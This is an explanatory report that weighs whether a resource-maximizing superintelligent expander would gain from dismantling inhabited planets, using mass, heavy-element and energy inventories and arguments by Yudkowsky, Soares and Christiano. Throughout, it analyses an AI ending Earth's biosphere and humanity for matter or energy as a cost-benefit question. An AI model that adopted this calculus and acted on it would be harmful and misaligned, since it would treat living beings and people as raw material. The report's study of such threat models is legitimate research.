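# Would a resource-maximizing expansion gain from dismantling inhabited planets?

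## What is being asked, and where does the question come from?

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence that far exceeds humans at nearly every intellectual task, including engineering. None exists yet. Philosophers, physicists and AI researchers who consider what one might do over very long periods often picture it spreading from star to star and turning what it finds into computers, power stations or more spacecraft. Some of those stars may have planets with life. The question is whether taking such a planet apart for its material would gain the superintelligence enough to justify the work.

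Resource-maximizing expansion is the spread through space of an agent, here called "the expander", that can always serve its aims better with more matter and energy. A life-bearing planet is a planet or moon with living things on or in it, even if only microbes, but no technology able to resist the expansion. Dismantling a planet means lifting its material out of its own gravity so that the expander can use it elsewhere.

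Even an AI with a trivial goal might seek as much matter and energy as it can get, because they help with a great many goals. This idea is called instrumental convergence. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) repeats the standard illustration, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible converts first the Earth and then growing chunks of the universe into paperclips. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that instrumental convergence pictures a mind as a single optimizer with one overriding goal, and that real minds may not work that way.

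*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proves a narrower version. Let $\Pi_1$ be the set of plans open to an agent without some resource, $\Pi_2$ the larger set it has with the resource, and $V(\pi)$ the expected value of a plan $\pi$ by the agent's own aims. If every old plan stays available at its old value, then

$$\sup_{\pi \in \Pi_2} V(\pi) \ge \sup_{\pi \in \Pi_1} V(\pi).$$

An agent's best achievable result cannot get worse when it gains options, though it may not get better either. The proof assumes that the agent gives up nothing to gain those options, whereas acquiring real resources takes time and can change the surroundings for the worse. A planet that was already in pieces and took nothing to acquire therefore could not leave the expander worse off. Actual planets have to be taken apart against their own gravity, and the time and energy this takes must be counted against any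 gain.

### Probes, swarms and heavy elements

The usual vehicle for such an expansion is the self-replicating probe, a small craft that builds copies of itself and larger industry from material it finds on arrival. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) traces the self-replicating machine to writings by the mathematician John von Neumann, published posthumously in 1966. In *The Search for Technosignatures*, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) describe probes that reach a star, mine material there, build more probes and send them on. They cite estimates that an advanced species could explore the disk of the galaxy in 50 million to a billion years at speeds well below that of light. Armstrong and Sandberg, in *Eternity in six hours* (2013), argue that a civilization that has already spread among the stars could travel between galaxies fairly easily.

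Reaching a new system therefore takes very little. Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, puts the requirement at one probe with good enough instructions. Everything after that has to come from local matter, so it matters where in the system the usable matter lies. A machine also has no special reason to choose a living world. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* distinguishes the gradual settling of inviting planets by a biological species from the indifferent spread of probes. For a probe, air and mild weather are probably more of a hindrance than a benefit.

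Most accounts have the probe's descendants build a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate collectors around a star that together catch most of its light. Wright (2020), in *Dyson Spheres*, explains that the physicist Freeman Dyson meant a loose collection of objects on independent orbits. Dyson called the solid shell of the popular image mechanically impossible. No net pull would keep a rigid shell centred on the star, so it would drift into the star unless something kept correcting its position. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) points out that a swarm also has a practical advantage, because the builders can use power from the first collectors to make later ones long before the swarm is complete.

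Collectors have to be made of solid material. Astronomers call all elements except hydrogen and helium heavy elements. Machines and rocky planets consist mostly of these, while stars and giant planets like Jupiter are mostly hydrogen and helium. How much heavy material a swarm would use depends on how thick it is. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) gives a figure of roughly one Earth mass for a shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun.

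### Powers of ten, energy and power

The numbers in this subject are too long to write out conveniently, so this report uses powers of ten. The number 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. Adding one to the exponent multiplies the number by ten, so 10^32 is a million times 10^26, though the two look similar in print.

Energy is an amount, measured in joules. Power is the rate at which energy flows, measured in watts, and one watt is one joule per second. A human body uses about 100 watts, which over the 86,400 seconds in a day comes to about 8.6 million joules. The Sun's total power, or solar output, is about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. That is about 3.3 × 10^31 joules in a day and 1.2 × 10^34 joules in a year.

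The distinction matters because taking a planet apart requires energy, while the time an expander needs to supply that energy depends on its power. The minimum required is the planet's gravitational binding energy, which is the energy needed to separate all of its material against its own gravity. *The Wealth of Planets*, a fictional sales pitch for planet-mining robots in Communications of the ACM, gives 2 × 10^30 joules for Mercury, close to the result of the textbook formula for a uniform ball. The Sun emits this much in about an hour and a half. An expander that had captured only a thousandth of the sunlight would need about two months, and longer if its machinery wasted some of the energy.

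### Three things that may be scarce

Whether a planet is worth having depends on what the expander is short of. If it is short of energy, the planet is worth little. The Earth receives one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, according to *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. If the expander is short of matter, particularly heavy elements, the planet is worth much more, because rocky planets are concentrated sources of these elements. Most of the system's remaining supply is inside the star, and the expander could get it only by star lifting, the removal of gas from a star to use as fuel or raw material.

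Time is the third candidate. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so distant galaxies keep passing beyond the reach of even the fastest craft. Olson concludes that a civilization wanting resources on the largest scale does best to expand as early and as aggressively as it can. This urgency favors dismantling a planet if it would provide material sooner than any other source, but counts against it if the work would tie up machinery for centuries.

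### Dismantling a planet and killing its life

A planet can lose all its life without being dismantled. A Dyson swarm would by default leave little sunlight for life on a planet outside it, and its collectors would also give off waste heat as infrared radiation. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that this radiation would cook the Earth unless someone aimed it carefully. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI that enclosed the Sun would let the Earth's living surface freeze, whether or not it had any use for the living things there.

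Much of the argument over what a superintelligence would do to the Earth relies only on the effects of shade and heat. It shows that an indifferent expander would probably end life on a planet, but it is little help in judging whether the expander would gain from dismantling the planet itself. This report is about dismantling. Shade and heat still matter as part of the cost of sparing, which is the share of its total resources that the expander gives up by leaving a living planet intact and habitable.

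### From Dyson to "too small to matter"

Wright traces the idea of enclosing a star to Olaf Stapledon's 1937 novel *Star Maker*, which Dyson credited. In 1960, Dyson worked out the numbers in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* to propose something for astronomers to look for. He argued that matter and energy ultimately limit an expanding technological species. In a system like ours, the accessible supply is the mass of Jupiter, 2 × 10^27 kilograms, and the whole output of the Sun. Industry growing at one percent a year would multiply by 10^12 in about 3,000 years, a very short time in the life of a star. Disassembling and rearranging a planet of Jupiter's size would take about 10^37 joules, equal to the Sun's total output over 800 years. Dyson calculated that Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, would form a layer two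 to three metres thick, enough to live in and to hold the machinery for using the sunlight.

Dyson claimed only that this may have happened somewhere, and his paper does not discuss inhabited planets. Its figures need care when applied to a machine. Dyson's shell is metres thick because its builders wanted somewhere to live, and his calculation treats all of Jupiter as building material, although most of it is hydrogen and helium. Jupiter has more than 300 times the Earth's mass, while a shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun would need only about one Earth mass. An expander that only wants light could therefore use far less matter than Dyson assumed, though one that wants to turn matter into computers might want more.

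By the 1990s writers were asking what resource-maximizing machines would do with the Earth. Platt's *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview with the roboticist Hans Moravec, reported a forecast that robot industry would first move to the asteroid belt for its minerals and lack of regulations, and that its descendants would later be tempted to use the Earth as well.

The reply that the Earth is too small to bother with had appeared by January 2001 on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. A contributor signing as Max M wrote that an uploaded mind (a human mind running on a computer) would leave the Earth's gravity at once and mine the rest of the solar system: "There is too much energy and materal elsewhere". Leitl (2001) answered that this holds only at the start, because compounding growth uses up the easy resources and then moves on to the harder ones. Leitl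 saw no reason for that growth to stop when only the Earth remained.

A sharper version of the argument appeared the next year. Bradbury (2002), in *Re: Post Singularity Earth*, placed the Earth "pretty far down" the list of bodies worth converting into computers, because even a superintelligence needs time and energy to lift material out of a gravity well. Corbin (2002) accepted that but asked why the AI should not remake the surface within days or weeks anyway. They were already discussing different things, Bradbury the bulk of the planet and Corbin the thin layer where everything lives.

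The best-known sentence in the debate comes from Yudkowsky (2008), a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which says that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". The sentence was a response to people who expect an AI to need a motive such as malice. It doesn't address the old reply that the atoms aren't worth the trouble of fetching. Yudkowsky wrote a later essay for MIRI, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, against that reply, which he attributes to "e/accs", people who want AI development to go as fast as possible. The reply also has more careful defenders. In a comment under Soares's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guessed that killing humanity would add between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion to an AI's resources.

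### The decision in words

An expander gains from dismantling a planet if the material's contribution to its aims outweighs the energy and delay of extraction plus any value the intact planet has to the expander.

Soares gives a simpler test for the Earth's biosphere, which is whether it holds more energy than it takes to extract. On this view, an indifferent AI need not choose between the Sun and the biosphere, since it can take both. This answers any argument based only on the Sun's greater size, but the test leaves out delay. Machines working on one planet are not working on an easier source, so the AI may still leave the planet until last. The test also leaves out the value of keeping the planet intact. Even a slight interest in doing so could matter if the gain from dismantling it is as small as Christiano guessed. Commenters under the post suggested several reasons to keep it, including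 scientific study, trade, and caution about how other powerful beings might react.

Nearly all of these sources are about the Earth and its people. *The Wealth of Planets* is a rare exception, in which robots go on to mine the planets of other stars. Prompted by an audience member, the speaker agrees that the robots should bypass worlds with biospheres, because destroying inhabited planets would be unethical. Nobody works out what the expansion would lose by bypassing them.

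A distant living world is a different case because the expander did not start there. *If Anyone Builds It* relies on the fact that an AI built by humans begins on Earth, with oceans to use as coolant and nearby matter for its first probes, so sparing the planet would slow it down while it has nothing else to use. A probe arriving from another star also starts small, but it can choose where to land, and an asteroid or a small moon may suit it better than a planet with strong gravity and an atmosphere.

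The other change is that nothing on the planet can build a rival superintelligence. Soares argues that humans who have built one superintelligence might build another, and that taking people apart is easier than guarding against them forever. Microbes and forests pose no such danger, so the case for dismantling a distant living planet has to rest on the value of its material.

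## How much of a planetary system's matter is in its rocky planets?

Rocky planets contain very little of a planetary system's matter. In the Solar System, the Sun has about 99.86 percent of the mass, and the giant planets have most of the rest. The four rocky planets together have about two Earth masses, out of a total of more than 333,000.

The table gives the inventory in Earth masses. The Kuiper belt is a ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune that includes Pluto, and the Oort cloud is a far more distant shell of comets. The heavy-element figures for the Sun and the giant planets were calculated for this report, as explained below.

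| Source | Total mass | Heavy elements |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun | 333,000 | about 5,000 (4,700 to 6,200) |
| Jupiter | 318 | about 36 (19 to 110) |
| Saturn | 95 | about 21 (16 to 43) |
| Uranus and Neptune | 32 | about 27 |
| The four rocky planets | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| All moons | 0.11 | nearly all |
| Asteroid belt | 0.0004 | nearly all |
| Kuiper belt | 0.02 to 0.1 | most |
| Oort cloud | perhaps 1 to several tens | most |

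The planets' masses are known very precisely from their pull on spacecraft and on each other. Estimates of the Oort cloud's mass are close to guesswork, because astronomers infer it from the few comets that fall inward and have to assume how many stay behind. The asteroid belt, which people often propose as the obvious source of material, has less than one percent of the mass of Mercury.

### Heavy elements in the Sun

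Each element in the Sun's outer layers absorbs particular wavelengths of light, and the strength of the resulting dark lines shows how much of the element is there. *Solar chemical composition* (Amarsi and Grevesse, 2026) puts heavy elements at 1.40 percent of the mass of those layers today and 1.49 percent of the gas from which the Sun formed. The first figure is lower because some heavy material has sunk toward the centre. That material is still inside the Sun, so the second figure is the better estimate for the Sun as a whole. The Sun has about 333,000 times Earth's mass, so it contains about 5,000 Earth masses of heavy elements (0.0149 × 333,000). The first figure would give about 4,700.

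A rival 2025 compilation by Lodders and colleagues gives 1.87 percent at formation, or about 6,200 Earth masses. Amarsi and Grevesse attribute the difference partly to a higher value for oxygen and partly to a larger correction for sinking. That correction comes from models that do not reproduce how much lithium and beryllium the Sun's outer layers have lost.

*The Chemical Composition of the Sun* (2025) describes evidence for a higher fraction, which fits standard models of the Sun's interior and measurements of solar neutrinos (particles released by fusion in the core). Amarsi and Grevesse answer that solar models have difficulty reproducing the neutrino measurements with either fraction, and that recent analyses of sound waves inside the Sun support the lower one. Their case looks somewhat stronger, but the choice makes little difference here, because using the higher fraction instead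 would reduce a planet's share of the heavy elements by only about a fifth.

### Heavy elements in the giant planets

Nobody knows exactly how much heavy material is mixed into the gas of Jupiter and Saturn or concentrated toward their centres. Lee, DeRocco and colleagues (2026), in *The Persistent Missing Mass Problem in Planet Formation*, use a simple relation to estimate the solid material, meaning roughly the heavy elements, in giant planets of other stars:

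$$M_{\text{solid}} = M_{\text{core}} + z\,M_{\text{planet}}$$

Here $M_{\text{core}}$ is 14.7 Earth masses and $z$, the heavy-element fraction of the gas, ranges from about 1.4 to 30 percent, with a middle value near 6.6 percent. The middle value gives Jupiter 14.7 + 0.066 × 318, or about 36 Earth masses of heavy elements, and Saturn about 21 (own calculation). The relation describes a varied population of planets and could be well off for any one of them, so the ranges in the table are wide. Uranus and Neptune are mostly rock and ice. If hydrogen and helium make up about 15 percent of their mass, the two planets add 27 Earth masses of heavy elements.

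The giant planets together would then have about 84 Earth masses of heavy elements, about 40 times as much as the rocky planets but less than two percent as much as the Sun.

### Earth's share

Two divisions follow from the table (own calculation). The first takes all matter, the second only heavy elements:

$$\frac{1}{333{,}000 + 445 + 2} \approx 3 \times 10^{-6}, \qquad \frac{1}{5{,}000 + 84 + 2} \approx \frac{1}{5{,}000}$$

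Earth contains about three millionths of the solar system's matter, but about one part in 5,000 of its elements heavier than helium. Including small bodies and the Oort cloud barely changes either fraction.

The second ratio is more useful for construction. Collectors, computers and spacecraft need solids such as metals, silicon and carbon compounds. Hydrogen can serve as fuel and as an ingredient in plastics, and helium as a coolant, but an expander cannot make a solar panel out of them. Comparing the Earth with the Sun's whole mass therefore understates the Earth's share of the building material by a factor of about 65.

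An expander with much better technology might treat all that hydrogen and helium as raw material too, if it could fuse them into heavier elements, as stars do, on an industrial scale.

The essay *On Eating the Sun* goes further and treats mass as the resource. It relies on a limit derived by the physicist Seth Lloyd, which says that a computer's maximum number of operations per second is proportional to its total energy. Nearly all of that energy is in its mass, by $E = mc^2$. A kilogram of hydrogen would then be worth as much as a kilogram of iron, and the Earth's share would drop back to three in a million. Nobody knows how to build a computer that comes close to Lloyd's limit, so mass is probably a poor measure of resources in the early stages of an expansion, though it could be the right one later.

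The Earth's share is larger for the elements that rocky planets concentrate. Oxygen and carbon make up most of the Sun's heavy material, whereas about a third of the Earth is iron. The abundances in Amarsi and Grevesse imply that the Sun has around 400 Earth masses of iron. The Earth has 0.32 Earth masses of iron, about one part in 1,250 of the Sun's amount, and its shares of silicon and magnesium are similar (own calculation). The Earth is a poor source of carbon and nitrogen.

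Everything so far assumes that the expander can get at the inside of the Sun. If it cannot, or not yet, the shares are very different:

- Of the heavy elements outside the Sun, the Earth has roughly one percent.
- Leaving out the giant planets and the Oort cloud as well, it has nearly half.

Earth therefore makes up anywhere from three millionths to almost half of the system's usable matter, depending on which material the expander can reach. How hard that material is to reach is a separate question. People who call the planet negligible usually have the low figure in mind, while those who consider it an obvious target are often thinking of something nearer the high one, since an AI that starts on Earth has little else at hand.

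A distant living world could be much smaller or larger than the Earth. A moon with the mass of Jupiter's Europa, 0.008 Earth masses, would contain about one part in 600,000 of the heavy elements in a Sun-like star's system. A rocky planet of five Earth masses would contain about one part in 1,000.

Other systems may also divide their material differently. Lee and colleagues estimate that an average star has 18 to 26 Earth masses of planets closer in than the Earth is to the Sun, where the Solar System has less than one. They estimate that planets farther out contain about 17 more Earth masses of solids. A single living planet may therefore have more lifeless neighbours of a similar kind than the Earth does. However, the average star in these estimates has only 0.56 times the Sun's mass, so a planet of a given mass makes up a larger share of its system's matter.

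### Gas and dust between the stars

Interstellar space in the disk of the galaxy contains on average about one hydrogen atom per cubic centimetre, plus some helium. About one percent of the mass is dust, tiny grains of rock, carbon and ice. Interstellar distances are usually given in parsecs, and one parsec is 3.26 light-years.

How much space would an expander have to sweep to collect one Earth mass of dust? The steps are as follows (own calculation):

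1. One hydrogen atom has a mass of 1.67 × 10^-27 kilograms, and a cubic metre at this density has a million of them. Helium raises the total by a factor of about 1.4, to 2.3 × 10^-21 kilograms per cubic metre.
2. One percent of this is dust, or 2.3 × 10^-23 kilograms per cubic metre.
3. The Earth's mass is 5.97 × 10^24 kilograms. Dividing by the dust density gives a volume of about 2.6 × 10^47 cubic metres.
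4. A sphere of that volume has a radius of 3.9 × 10^15 metres, which is 0.13 parsecs or 0.4 light-years.

If the gas is ten times thinner, the radius grows to 0.27 parsecs. Either way, the sphere is hundreds of times wider than Neptune's orbit.

Interstellar space still contains a large amount of dust in total. Near the Sun there is roughly one star for every ten cubic parsecs. At average interstellar density, that volume contains about 115,000 Earth masses of gas and more than 1,000 Earth masses of dust (own calculation). The dust alone has hundreds of times the mass of the Sun's rocky planets. Counting it would lower the Earth's share of heavy elements from one in 5,000 to about one in 6,000. But the dust would have to be collected, whereas gravity has already gathered the Earth's mass into a ball 6,400 kilometres in radius.

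*On Eating the Sun* describes the Sun as holding the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. At one atom per cubic centimetre, the interstellar gas within that distance would have about a quarter of the Sun's mass. The gas around the Sun is thinner than average, so the description is fair.

### Interstellar objects

Comets and asteroids that have escaped from their stars also drift through this space. Astronomers first saw one, 'Oumuamua, in 2017. It was perhaps a hundred metres across. Finding it suggested that such bodies are common. A typical estimate is one in every ten cubic astronomical units, where an astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

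If each has a mass of a billion kilograms, they come to about 1.5 Earth masses per star (own calculation). This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction. It depends on the mass of a body seen only as a point of light, and it leaves out larger objects, which are rarer but may contain most of the mass.

### Free-floating planets

Some planets orbit no star. Most of the small ones probably formed around a star before the gravity of a larger planet or a second star threw them out. They could be a large supply of rock and metal.

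Astronomers count them by gravitational microlensing. When an object passes almost exactly in front of a distant star, its gravity bends the star's light and makes the star look brighter for a while. Sumi, Koshimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Free-Floating planet Mass Function from MOA-II 9-year survey*, give the typical timescale $t$ for an object of mass $M$ as

$$t \approx 0.1\ \text{day} \times \sqrt{\frac{M}{5\ \text{Earth masses}}}$$

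An object as heavy as the Sun brightens the star for about a month, and one as heavy as the Earth for about an hour. These durations assume a typical distance and speed. In most events astronomers don't know the actual distance or speed, so they can estimate masses only for the population as a whole.

Sumi and colleagues used 3,535 events that a telescope in New Zealand recorded between 2006 and 2014. Six lasted less than half a day and were probably due to planets. After correcting for events the telescope would have missed, they estimated that there are 21 free-floating planets per star (range 8 to 44), counting those above a third of an Earth mass. They put the total mass of these planets at 80 Earth masses per star (range 33 to 153).

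This is still the standard figure, and *The Dynamics of Planetary Ejection* (2026) cites it. On the survey's fitted curve, about two thirds of the planets are lighter than the Earth, but nearly half the mass is in planets above 100 Earth masses (own calculation), which are mostly gas. Lee and colleagues therefore count only the solids and get about 40 Earth masses per star. Their estimate ranges from 3 to 99 Earth masses, as the number of planets ranges from 0.9 to 49.

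One of several reasons to suspect that the true figure is toward the lower end is that some of the planets may not be free-floating. Yee and Kenyon (2025), in *Microlensing Constraints on the Stellar and Planetary Mass Functions*, note that the same short events could come from planets orbiting more than about ten astronomical units from a star, too far out for the star to show up in the data. This hardly matters for an inventory, since the material exists in either case, though some of it would be counted as part of planetary systems.

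So far only one free-floating planet candidate has a directly measured mass, which is about three quarters of Saturn's. *Limits on a host star to the Saturn-mass free-floating planet candidate KMT-2024-BLG-0792/OGLE-2024-BLG-0516* (2026) reports a search that found no star within 90 astronomical units of the candidate. The search could have missed a star of less than about half the Sun's mass.

A more serious problem is whether there was enough material to make so many planets. Planets form in disks of gas and dust around young stars. Lee and colleagues calculate how much solid material the disks would have needed if planets grew by pebble accretion, in which a young planet captures small grains as they drift past. Most grains escape capture, so each star's disk would have needed about 900 to 2,200 Earth masses of solids to make 21 free-floating planets. The youngest disks in their sample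 have a median of about 200 Earth masses. The shortfall mostly disappears if planets grew from larger bodies instead, or if small free-floating planets are rarer than the survey's curve implies.

Simulations also give lower numbers. *Formation of Free-Floating Planets via Ejection* (Guo, Ida and Ogihara, 2025) modelled planets throwing each other out of single-star systems and found 1.2 free-floating planets per star, totalling 18 Earth masses. The model leaves out binary stars, which may eject many more planets.

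Estimates of the number of giant free-floating planets have fallen. *Gravitational Microlensing* (2026), a review, contrasts an earlier estimate of about two Jupiter-mass planets per star with later work that finds fewer than 0.25. The number of Earth-mass free-floating planets is still uncertain by more than a factor of 100, according to *Prospects for Reconstructing the Free-floating Planet Mass Function at the Population Level* (2025). NASA's Roman Space Telescope should greatly improve these estimates. Sumi and colleagues predict it will detect about 1,000 free-floating planets, including several hundred no heavier than Earth.

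There is almost no useful limit on the total mass of bodies smaller than planets. The *Gravitational Microlensing* review reports that bodies of a ten-thousandth of an Earth mass, a little lighter than the largest asteroid, number fewer than 14 million per cubic parsec. That limit would allow 14,000 Earth masses per star (own calculation), which is more than the mass of all the heavy elements in the Sun, so the real total must be far smaller.

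Free-floating planets plausibly hold a few to a hundred Earth masses of heavy elements per star. That is at most about two percent of the heavy elements in a star like the Sun, so it would make little difference to an expander that can take stars apart. For one that cannot, the central estimate of 40 Earth masses would be a good substitute for a single living planet. The nearest free-floating planet would typically be 1.4 light-years away if there are 21 per star, and about four light-years away if there is one per star (own calculation).

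### Why the share does not shrink as the expansion grows

As the expander takes over more stars, any one planet matters less and less, but living planets in general do not become less important.

Suppose the expander reaches $N$ systems, each with an average mass $M$ of heavy elements. A fraction $f$ of them have one living planet, with an average mass $m$. The share of all the heavy elements that is in living planets is then

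$$\frac{f \times N \times m}{N \times M} = f \times \frac{m}{M}$$

The number of systems cancels out because a larger expansion reaches proportionally more of everything, including living planets. Counting interstellar dust or free-floating planets increases $M$, but by the same amount per star however far the expansion goes.

The share of heavy elements in living planets depends on how common life is. The Earth has one part in 5,000 of the Solar System's heavy elements, and if every system had a living planet with the same share, the overall share would also be one part in 5,000. If only one system in a thousand had such a planet, it would be one part in five million, and if one in a billion did, one part in five trillion. Nobody knows which is closest, because the Earth is the only living planet anyone has found.

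Sparing only the Earth would mean giving up much less. In a galaxy of 100 billion systems like the Sun's, the Earth would have about one part in 5 × 10^14 of the heavy elements, and its share of the total would keep falling as the expander moved on to other galaxies. Christiano's guess about what an AI would gain by killing humanity was also about a single case, so it does not apply to a rule of sparing every living planet. The share at stake under that rule could be thousands of times larger than his guess, or smaller than it, depending on $f$.

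## How much energy could a living planet supply?

An expander that doesn't need a planet's metals might still want the planet as fuel. Planets store energy in several forms, and the Earth's largest store is more than 10^19 times its smallest. How much of this energy an expander could use depends almost entirely on its technology.

The table lists the Earth's energy stores and how long the Sun takes to emit the same amount (own calculation). The figures are totals, so they don't subtract losses or the energy needed to extract the fuel.

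| Store | Energy in joules | Time of solar output |
|---|---|---|
| Living matter, burned | 2 × 10^22 | 60 microseconds |
| Known coal, oil and gas, burned | 4 × 10^22 | 0.1 milliseconds |
| Rotation | 2 × 10^29 | 9 minutes |
| Heat inside the planet | about 10^31 | 7 hours |
| Deuterium in the oceans, fused | 2 × 10^31 | half a day |
| Uranium and thorium, split | 3 × 10^31 | a day |
| Motion around the Sun | 3 × 10^33 | 80 days |
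| Ordinary hydrogen in the oceans, fused | 10^35 | 8 years |
| Oxygen, magnesium and silicon, fused into iron | 2 × 10^38 | 17,000 years |
| The whole mass, converted | 5.4 × 10^41 | 44 million years |

### Burning the living matter

Life on Earth contains about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, around 450 billion of it in plants. *The Woody Planet* attributes about 60 percent of the total to the wood of trees. The energy follows in three steps (own calculation):

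1. Dry living matter is about half carbon. *Unveiling patterns in human dominated landscapes* uses the same factor of two to convert carbon to dry mass. That gives 1,100 billion tonnes, or 1.1 × 10^15 kilograms.
2. A kilogram of dry wood releases about 2 × 10^7 joules when it burns.
3. Multiplying the two gives 2.2 × 10^22 joules.

Most of this fuel isn't strictly alive. *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life* treats 90 percent of plant carbon as non-living wood.

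Fossil fuels add a little more. *Do Bio-Ethanol and Synthetic Ethanol Produced from Air-Captured CO2* lists about 940 billion tonnes of carbon in coal, oil and gas, which would release roughly twice as much energy as the living matter. Sedimentary rock holds far more carbon, but the available oxygen limits how much could burn. Using up all the oxygen in the Earth's air would release about 1.5 × 10^25 joules, as much as the Sun emits in 0.04 seconds (own calculation).

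A distant living planet might have no free oxygen. The Earth had almost none for its first two billion years, though it had microbes for much of that time. To burn the living matter on such a planet, an expander would have to bring oxygen or make it, and making it from water or rock takes at least as much energy as the burning would release.

### Soares's square metre

According to Soares, an AI would still have a reason to burn the biosphere, because extra energy early on would speed up its thinking and its probes, letting it reach more galaxies before they pass out of range. Writing from memory, Soares guessed that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as that area receives from a day's sunlight.

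Averaged over day and night, the seasons and all latitudes, about 185 watts of sunlight reach each square metre of the ground. That is 16 million joules a day. The comparison then depends on which square metre one picks (own calculation):

| Area | Energy from burning one square metre | Days of sunlight at the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Whole Earth, including oceans | 43 million joules | 3 |
| All land | 150 million joules | 9 |
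| Forest | 430 million joules | 27 |

*The Woody Planet* estimates that forests store close to 80 percent of all biomass. The forest figure assumes this biomass is spread over the 40 million square kilometres that forests cover. The land figure assumes all biomass is on land, which is nearly true because the sea has only about one percent. Each ratio falls by almost half if the comparison is with sunlight above the atmosphere, where a collector in space would catch it.

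So Soares's guess is about right for land, roughly three times too high for the planet as a whole, and too low for a forest. Even in a forest, the advantage of burning the wood over collecting sunlight doesn't last long. If a power station turns 40 percent of the wood's energy into electricity, and solar panels on the same ground convert 20 percent of the light, the panels will have generated as much electricity as the wood in less than two months.

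For an AI that starts on Earth, the biosphere could still be a useful early supply of energy. Humanity uses about 1.7 × 10^13 watts, according to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (Wright, Griffith and colleagues, 2014), a study of how to look for the waste heat of alien industry. The energy in all of Earth's living matter would meet that demand for about 40 years. An expander that had captured a billionth of its star's light would collect the same amount of energy in 16 hours. A probe from another star could do this in open space, without landing or harvesting anything.

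Keeping the biosphere as a power source wouldn't make sense. By the estimate Wright and colleagues use, photosynthesis on Earth captures about 2 × 10^14 watts, about a thousandth of the sunlight reaching the planet.

### Motion and heat

The Earth stores energy in its rotation and orbital motion. To collect the orbital energy, an expander would have to slow the entire planet, which would then fall toward the Sun. Wright and colleagues estimate the gravitational and kinetic energy of all the planets at about 10^35 joules, or about as much as the Sun emits in eight years. Nearly all of it is Jupiter's.

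One estimate puts the planets' chemical energy at around 10^36 joules, assuming that every atom gives up about as much energy as in a typical chemical reaction. This is generous, because most of the Earth's rock consists of elements that have already combined with oxygen and have little chemical energy left to release. The iron in the Earth's core and the hydrogen in Jupiter would burn, but there isn't nearly enough free oxygen for either.

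The Earth stores more energy as internal heat than as rotation, but that heat reaches the surface at only about 47 trillion watts. At that rate, 10^31 joules would take almost seven billion years to come out. An expander that wanted the energy sooner would have to dig up the hot rock.

### Nuclear fuels in the sea and the rock

Deuterium is a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses more easily than ordinary hydrogen. About one in 6,400 hydrogen atoms in seawater is deuterium, so the oceans contain around 4.8 × 10^16 kilograms of it. Fusing a kilogram of deuterium, and then the products that also fuse readily, releases about 3.5 × 10^14 joules. Fusing all the deuterium in the oceans this way would release 1.7 × 10^31 joules, which is as much energy as the Sun emits in half a day (own calculation).

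Extracting this fuel would not require dismantling the planet. An expander could filter out the deuterium, return the water, and lift the fuel into space using a tiny fraction of the energy the fuel contains. It might not need to, since Jupiter has more than a million times as much deuterium, though it makes up a smaller share of the hydrogen there.

Uranium and thorium release energy when their nuclei split. The Earth's mantle and crust contain about 4 × 10^17 kilograms of the two, assuming 20 parts per billion of uranium and 80 of thorium. At 8 × 10^13 joules per kilogram, that comes to 3 × 10^31 joules, about as much as the Sun emits in a day. Releasing most of this energy requires breeder reactors, which turn the common forms of these elements into ones that split easily.

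About a third of the Earth's uranium and thorium is in the continental crust, where a kilogram of average rock has as much nuclear energy as 18 kilograms of coal. The concentration is much lower deeper down, so a kilogram of average mantle and crust together has only about 8 million joules, less than a third as much as a kilogram of coal. Extracting all the uranium and thorium would mean taking apart most of the planet, and the planet's gravitational binding energy is several times greater than the energy in its uranium, thorium and deuterium combined. An expander limited to these fuels would therefore lose energy by dismantling the Earth for them. It would do better to extract fuel from the sea and the crust, or to collect sunlight instead.

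Ordinary hydrogen is a much bigger store of energy. The oceans contain about 1.6 × 10^20 kilograms of it, and fusing that into helium would release 10^35 joules. The Sun runs on this reaction, but so slowly that even at its centre each cubic metre generates less than 300 watts. A practical reactor would need a far faster way to fuse hydrogen, and nobody has one.

### Fusing rock into iron

Rock is, in principle, nuclear fuel. When light nuclei fuse, the product has slightly less mass than the ingredients, and the missing mass is released as energy. Iron has close to the lowest mass per particle of any nucleus, so lighter elements can release energy by fusing into iron. Oxygen would lose 0.084 percent of its mass this way, magnesium 0.054 percent and silicon 0.034 percent.

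The Earth is about 30 percent oxygen, 15 percent magnesium and 16 percent silicon by mass. The fraction of its mass that would turn into energy is therefore (own calculation)

$$0.30 \times 0.00084 + 0.15 \times 0.00054 + 0.16 \times 0.00034 \approx 0.0004$$

That is about 2 × 10^38 joules, or 17,000 years of the Sun's total output. The iron that makes up another third of the planet would add no energy.

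Very massive stars fuse oxygen and silicon near the end of their lives, at temperatures of billions of degrees. This fusion is difficult because nuclei repel each other electrically, and two oxygen nuclei do so 64 times as strongly as two hydrogen nuclei at the same distance. No known reactor design could produce more energy from this fusion than it used.

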